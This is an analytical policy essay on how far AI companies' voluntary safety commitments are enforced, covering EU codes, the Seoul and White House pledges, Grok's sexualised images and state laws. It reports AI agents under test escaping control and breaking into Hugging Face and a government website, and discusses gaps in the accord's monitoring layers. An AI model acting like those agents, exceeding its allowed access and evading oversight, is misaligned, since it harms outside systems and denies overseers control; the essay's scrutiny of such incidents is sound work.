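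Meta got credit for its signature immediately. MLex put Meta first in its headline, *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026). The European Commission (2026) named Meta in a short list of "well-established and prominent AI companies" that had committed to the code, and wrote that signatories "signal their intention to promote public trust in AI". It also offered signatories much the same favourable treatment as it had under the first code. All this came before anyone could have tested a watermark under the new rules. One of the harder promises, to make detection tools work with one another, isn't due until February 2027.

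xAI did not sign. Neither it, X nor their parent company SpaceX appears on the list, and nor do DeepSeek or Alibaba.

| Company | EU code on general-purpose models (2025) | EU code on AI-generated content (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Signed in full, with public reservations | Signed, with public reservations |
| Microsoft | Signed in full, while calling for a simpler Act | Signed |
| Meta | Refused, with a public explanation | Signed Section 1, with public reservations |
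| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only, with a public explanation | Not on the list |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not on the list, no public explanation | Not on the list |

xAI's absence attracted little attention, although it had by then been at the centre of the largest scandal over AI-generated images in Europe. Its absence shouldn't be over-read. A watermark would identify a fake nude as AI-generated without preventing anyone from making it, and xAI has the same legal duty to mark Grok's images as a company that signed. Systems that were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so there has been almost no time to see whether xAI has done so.

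### Grok's sexualised images

In August 2025, the month xAI's name first appeared beneath the list of signatories, the company added a "Spicy Mode" to Grok's website that could generate adult content, including nudity. On X, which has Grok built in, users increasingly asked the chatbot to undress people in photographs. The timeline comes from *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates algorithms.

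AI Forensics collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted on X between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, without selecting for any kind of content. It found that 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people were women. About 2% showed someone who appeared to be under 18, though not always in minimal attire. Simple requests were enough to get the images, and users had not tricked the system. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images were generated and spread on X, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

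Governments reacted within days.

| Date in January 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 | French authorities opened an investigation after complaints from two members of parliament |
| 8 | The Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 9 | X limited image generation to paying subscribers |
| 12 | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X; Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok |
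| 14 | California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI |
| 15 | X announced measures to stop Grok making intimate images of real people |
| 26 | The Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the DSA |

By the middle of the month, the share of images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%. This large drop took two weeks and followed public anger and threats of enforcement. Nothing suggests that xAI's promises in the safety chapter contributed to it.

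#### Why the Commission used the DSA

According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), officials are examining whether X properly assessed and limited the risks of building Grok into its platform, including the spread of illegal images, and whether it sent the Commission a risk assessment beforehand. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, traces the main duties to Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which bind X because of its size. The Commission was already investigating X and had fined it €120 million in December 2025 for breaches of advertising transparency, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*.

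The DSA was the obvious tool in January 2026, because the Commission could already fine X under it but couldn't fine xAI under the AI Act until August. AI Forensics argued that officials should use xAI's signature too. An appendix to the safety chapter lists risks from illegal content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. AI Forensics read the signature as a commitment to identify those risks, and it asked the AI Office to investigate whether xAI had done so.

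This seems to be the most direct attempt anyone has made to hold xAI to what it signed, but it had weaknesses. The code is not legally binding, and the chapter's duties depend on whether Grok counts as a model with systemic risk, which AI Forensics itself wanted the Office to establish. xAI had made that classification harder to contest by signing a chapter meant only for providers of such models. The Office's first-year leniency towards signatories may also have protected xAI slightly in January. That leniency ended in August 2026, and no inquiry into xAI's compliance with the chapter has become public since.

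The chapter could have mattered most outside X, because it applies to a company's models wherever the company offers them. AI Forensics considered Grok's own website and mobile apps to be outside the DSA, so as pressure on X grew, people could still make explicit images there with the same technology. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, reads the DSA more broadly. After examining the legal and technical links between X and Grok, she concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. X did not do so in any of its three annual risk reports, one of which classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

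If Vergnolle is right, the Commission can reach Grok's website without xAI's signature, whereas if AI Forensics is right, the signed chapter is one of the few tools it has there, and it has not visibly used it. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) ("Despite its promises, Grok continues to host non-consensual sexual deepfakes") reported in June, citing a Wired investigation, that dozens of such images of celebrities and an American elected official were still available on the site. Clubic also reported that SpaceX, in documents for its stock market listing, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million. That estimate covers far more than Europe, but it is much larger than any fine the Commission has imposed on X.

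Vergnolle also cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. In the middle of that year, xAI promised the EU a full system for finding and limiting serious risks, and received credit as a company that "supports AI safety". An official would have learned more by asking how many people worked on safety than by looking at the signature.

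#### Parliament asked for a ban

At a hearing on 26 January, members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to use its full powers under the DSA against Grok over the images (Andrews, *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*). Members from five political groups, from the centre-right to the left, also asked whether the AI Act already prohibited apps that digitally undress people (CADE, *EU lawmakers urge ban on AI nudification apps after Grok controversy*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the Parliament that the Commission was considering an explicit ban, according to the European Newsroom.

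The EU's ban on nudification apps applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It prohibits AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, whether or not a company has signed a code. Politicians chose to write this new prohibition after seeing a signatory of the safety chapter produce such images, and there is little sign that they considered enforcing the signatory's promise first.

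The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the Parliament had raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for applying the ban. Google had signed the 2025 code and Meta had refused it. As the ban took effect, the Commission asked both companies, along with Apple, how they were stopping nudification apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026).

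Vergnolle doubts that adding prohibitions is better than vigorously enforcing Europe's existing rules, and warns that the American administration is pressing European regulators to scale back the DSA. On 3 December she described the Grok investigation as still undecided. The order requiring X to preserve its Grok documents expires at the end of the month.

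## What has it cost a company to break a commitment it signed?

AI companies that broke their commitments have so far faced some bad publicity and a few letters that were awkward to answer. No government appears to have fined a company or taken anything away from it for breaking the White House or Seoul commitments. The most serious case is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which concerns what the company told the public about its testing and the damage its models did. California could bring most of those claims against a company that had signed nothing.

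| Company and promise | Alleged breach | Who complained | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: the Seoul commitments on testing and transparency | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report | 60 British legislators, August 2025 | Google named some of its outside testers |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for safety research (its own promise) | Reportedly never provided it | Five US senators, July 2024 | OpenAI repeated the promise |
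| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fell behind (its own policy) | Removed the promise | Campaigners and the press, February 2026 | The change stands |
| OpenAI: its published safety framework | Released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards it described | The Midas Project, February 2026 | No known penalty |
| OpenAI: public assurances about controlled testing | Its agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face | California's attorney general, November 2026 | Lawsuit pending |

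### Google and the late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, saying the model beat its rivals by "meaningful margins". On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow at the full launch. TIME noted that Google had already offered the model to all its free users. Google published a model card with a brief section on safety 22 days after the release. On 28 April it replaced the card with a 17-page version that mentioned "third-party external testers" but didn't name them.

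Two of the promises Google made in Seoul applied here. It had agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, taking account of outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain how outsiders such as governments took part in the assessment, "if at all". PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by a group that campaigns to halt development of more powerful AI, argues that Google broke the first promise in spirit and the second outright. That seems a fair reading. Google said it had tested the model internally before release, and "as appropriate" leaves it wide discretion over outside evaluations. But it could have kept the second promise with a single sentence, even one admitting that no government had tested the model. When Fortune asked directly about the UK AI Security Institute in April, Google did not answer.

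PauseAI UK made the complaint in an open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which 60 legislators had signed when it appeared on 29 August. It asks Google DeepMind's chief executive for a definition of "deployment" that covers any model the public can use, a timetable for safety reports on future models, and the names of outside testers with the dates of their tests. The signatories included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, but none spoke for the government and only 14 sat in the House of Commons. The rest were peers, bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, many of whom had signed after PauseAI's volunteers emailed them.

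Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It also told TIME that it had shared the model with the testing firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis and, only after the release, with the AI Security Institute. So the explanation Google had promised in Seoul came about five months late, when a journalist asked about a letter from legislators. No other concrete result of the letter has become public.

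In July 2025 a member of Parliament had already asked the British government for its assessment of Google's compliance with its commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) reproduces the exchange. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, gave no assessment, but said the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and welcomed Google's latest safety framework. Clark gave nearly the same answer when asked how the government would make sure that every signatory kept its promises.

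Ministers had a reason to be gentle with Google. Britain had helped write the Seoul commitments, and its AI Security Institute was one of the few bodies able to check them, but the Institute gets to test unreleased models only because companies let it. Publicly accusing Google could have lost the Institute its access.

The cost to Google also depended little on how its conduct compared with other companies'. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London. OpenAI had published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days late, the same delay as Google's. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and that OpenAI published no report at all for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Legislators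 sent neither Meta nor OpenAI a comparable letter.

Fortune (2025) argued that the late report also broke the White House commitments, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly within their scope. Google marketed the model as ahead of its rivals. No American official appears to have complained, and the president whose staff had collected the commitments had left office by then.

### OpenAI and the senators

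In July 2024 Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four other senators wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, after former employees had criticised its safety practices. Their first question was whether OpenAI would honour its promise to spend 20% of its computing resources on AI safety research (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). The senators cited a Fortune report that the company had never done so. They asked for an answer by 13 August.

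OpenAI had made that promise on its own initiative in July 2023, the month it signed the White House commitments, which contain no such figure. The senators were therefore holding it to a public statement rather than a signed commitment. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise, NDTV reported.

The reply settled little because only OpenAI knows how it uses its computers, which makes even a numerical promise hard to enforce. OpenAI had originally promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, spread over four years. The senators described this as 20% of the company's resources, a much larger amount because OpenAI was expanding fast. OpenAI could keep the narrower promise while using only a small share of its later capacity for safety.

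Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan followed in August with a letter asking how OpenAI protected whistleblowers and handled conflicts of interest, so that they could judge whether "federal intervention may be necessary", according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024). They quoted Altman's 2023 Senate testimony that companies must test their models before release and publish the results. Individual members of Congress can't compel a company to answer, and neither letter led to a penalty.

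### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the first version of its safety framework, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original policy, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when capabilities outran safety procedures.

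Anthropic removed the commitment that could have stopped it from building a model in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version promises more disclosure, adding a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", regular risk reports and a procedure for outside experts to review them. It also separates the company's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans, and an appendix contains "Commitments Related to Competitors".

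Anthropic's main argument, quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), was that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that it was responding to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

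This argument is serious and may be right. But competitors were also racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and a pledge to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company. A company that drops the pledge once competitors get close shows that the pledge was always conditional.

#### Did the change break the Seoul commitments?

In Seoul, Anthropic had also promised not to build or release a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its own thresholds. Changing the policy did not break that promise. Anthropic would break it by building or releasing such a model, and nobody has shown that it has. Anthropic also published and explained the change, as the Seoul text requires.

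Anthropic's reasoning conflicts with the Seoul promise, which has no exception for a company whose competitors carry on. Anthropic now argues that stopping alone may be the wrong thing to do. If a model crossed a threshold and Anthropic couldn't bring it back under, the company's policy would conflict with the promise it signed.

No government appears to have objected, including the two that collected the Seoul signatures. The complaints came from the press and from people who follow AI safety closely. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, reported that many of them thought Anthropic had broken its word, and asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. The Pentagon punished Anthropic within weeks of the change, but because it refused to drop its limits on military use.

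Nine months later Anthropic delayed training a model, although no clause required it to. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its security and the quality of its alignment work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment. The delay was short, at six weeks, and Amodei said no particular incident had prompted it.

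The company's shares rose on the news, according to the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This is some evidence against the claim that no company can afford to slow down alone, though one day's trading proves little. When a Conservative MP asked whether the British government had discussed the delay with Washington, a Foreign Office minister described Britain's general work on AI safety and neither praised nor criticised the company (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

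### Deception law

The main federal law against broken promises in the United States is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and likely to affect what they buy or use. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A voluntary promise can therefore have legal force once a company repeats it to customers.

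Suppose the FTC wanted to act against a company that had signed the White House commitments and skipped the red-teaming. It would have to show three things:

1. The company told the public that it carried out these tests. A clear statement in a model card would do, but a promise to "work toward" something would probably be too vague.
2. The statement was false or misleading. The FTC can demand internal documents to find out, which journalists and academics can't.
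3. The statement mattered to customers. A hospital might choose a chatbot because its maker claimed to test for bias, but few people can have chosen one because its maker had signed a White House pledge.

Even a successful case might cost a company little at first, because the FTC generally can't fine it for a first deceptive statement under section 5. The FTC obtains an order, often through a settlement, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks the order. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid a $5 billion penalty for violating the resulting order.

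The FTC does not appear to have brought any such case over an AI safety commitment, although the White House chief of staff promised in 2023 to use every federal lever to enforce the first ones. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, published by the privacy association IAPP, mentions reports in the autumn of 2026 that the agency was likely to escalate a probe into the cybersecurity practices of OpenAI and other developers.

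### State laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how well they are following it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had agreed to publish much the same document, so SB 53 attached a penalty to a framework many of them had already written. GovAI notes that companies' voluntary frameworks also served as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

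Two more state laws take effect in January 2027, so no company has yet been penalized under either. New York's will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires. Large developers must pay for these audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

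These laws do not stop a company from withdrawing a promise, so a company that expects to break one can avoid a breach by openly rewriting it first. SB 53 enforces a company's current framework, which the company may change if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic removed the pause from its policy seven weeks after SB 53 took effect, which is the kind of change the law allows, and had published three further versions by the end of May.

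#### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, The Midas Project, the watchdog that had noticed Anthropic's missing White House commitments, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company classed as "high" risk for cybersecurity, without the safeguards OpenAI's own framework required at that level.

OpenAI said the framework's extra safeguards were unnecessary because the model lacked the kind of autonomy that would trigger them. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove this, since its previous, weaker model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets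 is".

The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. No penalty or formal finding on the complaint has become public since. Still, OpenAI could have ignored the Midas Project under the Seoul commitments, whereas under SB 53 it might have to persuade a court that its reading of its own framework is right.

#### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

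Attorney General Rob Bonta did go to court nine months later, over something more serious. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026).

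The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. Attorney General Bonta calls those assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

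Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* had anticipated enforcement from his office because of SB 53's passage, but he did not base the case on that law. The misleading assurances support the unfair competition claim, so OpenAI would be in a better position on that claim if it had said less. The nuisance claim concerns danger to the public, so Bonta could bring it against a company that had never promised anything.

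Bonta had also extracted a promise from OpenAI a year earlier. OpenAI needed his office to let its restructuring proceed, and after a year-and-a-half investigation he announced in October 2025 that he had secured concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). His complaint now accuses the company of putting growth first. Unlike the ministers who collected signatures in Seoul, he had legal authority over OpenAI both when it made the promise and when he concluded that it had fallen short.

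### Is it cheaper never to promise?

Signing a commitment exposes a company to criticism for breaking it. PauseAI could quote the Seoul text against Google but had no signed commitment to quote against DeepSeek or Alibaba. Deception law has a similar effect, because it punishes misleading statements and companies that say less make fewer of them. Critics of enforcement can therefore argue that punishing broken promises discourages companies from making them and would hurt the most open companies most.

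An example with invented figures shows when this would happen. Suppose signing is worth 10 to a company in praise and access, and officials impose a penalty of 40 on any company they conclude has broken its word. If the text is precise, officials might wrongly blame a careful company 5% of the time and catch a careless one 50% of the time. The careful company expects to lose 2 and signs, while the careless one expects to lose 20 and doesn't. If the text is vague, officials might wrongly blame the careful company 30% of the time. It then expects to lose 12, more than signing is worth, so it doesn't sign either.

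Enforcement discourages companies from signing, but when the text is precise, it mainly discourages those whose signatures would mislead officials. The objection to enforcement is strongest when the text is vague, as in the White House commitments. Google and its critics disagreed, plausibly and perhaps in good faith, about whether an "experimental" release counts as deployment. If guessing wrong had carried a large fine, lawyers would have advised against signing.

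Companies now lose so little by breaking a signed commitment that the risk deters hardly anyone from signing. If the loss in the example were 4 instead of 40, a careless company would expect to lose 2 even under the precise text, and would sign. Recent signings fit this. Google signed the EU's code on AI-generated content a year after its Gemini troubles, and OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Paris Call in November 2026. None of the three seems to have concluded that signing was a mistake.

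The companies may instead have learned to word their commitments carefully, as the hedges in the Paris Call and most safety frameworks suggest. State laws could strengthen that habit, because a company that must obey its own framework has a reason to promise less in it. SB 53 lists topics a framework must cover but lets the company choose its thresholds and responses. To remove the advantage of promising little, a law would have to set some of those thresholds and responses itself.

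Britain may be moving that way, and broken promises there could have consequences for the whole industry. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The minister, Narayan (2026), told another committee that month that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

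*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concluded in November that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents. It listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to inspect a model or halt its release. If Parliament fills them, the new duties will bind companies whether or not they kept their promises.

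## Did the September 2026 White House accord take the place of legislation?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The same day in the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked Mark Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board by objecting to it. The Senate's AI talks had stalled before anyone signed the accord, so the timing doesn't show that the companies' promises killed the bill. The accord is more likely to affect what Congress does in 2027.

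### What the companies agreed to do

Trump published the accord on Truth Social as one page of text and one of signatures. He called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term he now prefers for AI, but the document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". He signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

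They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and after release. They cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
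2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices.

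The first layer should stop an AI agent from leaving its test environment and attacking another company, or at least raise an alarm. If the alarm fails, the internal team or the auditor should have noticed the fault earlier, and the directors should have insisted on a repair. California alleges that OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. If so, working versions of these layers would have been a real improvement.

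The weakness is that the auditor in the third layer checks whether controls are "operating as intended", so the result depends on how much the company intended to do. If a company decides to review its agents' activity once a week and staff do so, the control is operating as intended and an auditor could approve it. An attack as long as the one on Hugging Face could begin and end between two reviews.

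The accord also sets no level of risk at which a company should stop, whereas the Seoul signatories at least promised to choose such a level themselves. It appoints nobody to enforce the four layers and contains no penalty. The auditors' findings go to the board committee, and the company has no duty to publish them or send them to the government. The committee may also have limited power in some companies. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and so decides who sits on the board.

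Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI, states that the document "mandates" the four layers and lists what companies "must" do. Mascellino kept the word "should". The difference matters because a company that ignores something it "should" do has arguably not broken a promise, and because deception law is hard to apply to such loose wording. But Mascellino also reports a firmer commitment: the signatories committed themselves to the measures whether or not they become law.

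### Who signed

Meta had refused to sign the EU code 14 months earlier, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the law. Neither complaint applies to the accord, a one-page text that no regulator enforces. The EU code would have required Meta to send its safety framework and model reports to the AI Office, while under the accord it reports to its own directors. Meta's signature on the accord is therefore weak evidence that it had changed its mind about outside supervision.

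xAI had never signed the 2023 White House commitments, so this was its first safety pledge in Washington of that kind. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, in Seoul and in Brussels, were not among the six, and neither company's reason is publicly known. An official who went by this list would put Meta and xAI ahead of Microsoft on safety, and an official in Brussels who went by the EU code would do the reverse.

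Nvidia differs from the other signatories because it mainly sells chips. It also develops models, but how much the accord commits it to depends on whether any of them count as frontier models, a term that no published account of the text defines.

### A summer of break-ins

At least three of the six companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. The most recent disclosure came the week before the signing, when OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government website, according to Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026). Technology executives had also been warning publicly about what they were building. Two weeks before the accord, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described those warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington".

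At the White House, Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", although the victim of the best-known break-in was the one who discovered it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Trump also explained why he preferred self-policing. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters, as quoted by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Inspection is difficult, but his own administration had already done a good deal of it through CAISI, the government's testing centre, with staff who knew how to do it and agreements that let them.

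Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball noted that he omitted the FTC, the agency best placed to act if a company misleads customers about its safety work. The omission may have been accidental, but it is consistent with his view that the promise was only morally binding.

Other news that day made the promise look harder to keep. During OpenAI's annual event for developers, The New York Times reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Basu reported that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus for its stock market listing, had warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An official who wanted to know how the two companies handled danger could have learned more from the Times report and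 the prospectus than from the signatures.

#### "Accepting responsibility" or "a start"

The people involved disagreed about what the signatures had achieved. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu read this as declaring the job done. Sacks gave the companies full credit on the first day, as the Biden White House had done in 2023.

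Two signatories claimed less for the accord. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and Duball quotes Zuckerberg using the same phrase. Amodei added that how to deal with AI's "very real risks" was still under discussion. They may have wanted different things to follow, since Amodei had been the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down frontier development and Zuckerberg's company had campaigned against European rules.

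Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. On this account, self-regulation was the policy, with nothing further to come. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" that could lead to a self-regulatory standard, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

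Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the approach. He told NPR, in remarks Duball quotes, that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology was already pursuing liability through a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A court can award damages in such a case regardless of what the company has signed.

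#### The headlines

Reporters were more careful than they had been in 2023, though not much more informative. In a rough sample of ten headlines about the day, two of them on the same ANI story, five put "morally binding" or "self-police" in quotation marks, showing that the phrase was someone else's. Tom's Hardware went further in *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*, asking below the headline, "Will this be enough to keep us safe?"

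None of the ten headlines contained the word "voluntary". No court will enforce a "morally binding" promise, but a hurried reader may remember only "binding", especially after reading Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Webindia123 also reported in that headline that tighter guardrails were likely.

Some of the attention went to a separate order Trump signed that day, which told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) led with that order and put the accord second. Trump also asked Congress to write the new term into law. As far as the reports show, that was the only AI legislation he requested that day.

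### Would Warner's bill have passed without the accord?

Senators had at least three AI safety bills under way that September. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a bipartisan bill. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had a second, and Warner had a third. The order of events is the best evidence of how the accord affected these bills.

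| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 September | Semafor reported new disagreements in the bipartisan talks over how far a bill should go |
| 15 September | Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill; Roll Call reported that consensus was elusive and Trump still opposed regulation |
| 29 September, before dawn | Semafor reported that the bipartisan talks were at a standstill |
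| 29 September, later | The six companies signed the accord; Cruz objected to Warner's bill |
| 30 September | Cruz blocked a Republican senator's bill on deepfakes |
| 1 October | Warner promised to keep pushing his bill |

*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described the Cruz–Klobuchar bill as the most likely vehicle for action in 2026, but the bill was already in trouble. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published at 4:43 on the morning of the signing, reported that both negotiators said the committee would not act before the November election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said, so the committee could consider it only in the short session between the election and the new Congress. He said the delay frustrated him.

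The accord therefore can't have caused the stalemate, unless senators slowed down because they knew it was coming. That is possible, since the White House must have prepared the document beforehand, but I found no sign of it in the reporting. Senators were divided over how strict a law should be, and the president was against one. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) gave both explanations two weeks before the accord.

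Warner's bill had even less chance. The Senate often passes minor or uncontroversial bills by unanimous consent, in which a senator asks for passage without a vote and any colleague can block it by objecting. After an objection, supporters usually need time on the Senate's calendar, which the majority leader controls, and 60 votes to end debate. The Republicans ran the Senate, and Warner is a Democrat. The procedure could still work for him. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reported that the Senate passed two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and on customer service at the tax agency. But at least one Republican was always likely to object to a bill for a new AI regulator.

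The next day, Cruz single-handedly blocked a bill by his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which cites Politico. The accord has nothing to do with deepfakes, and Cruz and Blackburn had long quarrelled over how to regulate AI. He evidently had reasons for stopping AI bills that didn't depend on the companies' signatures.

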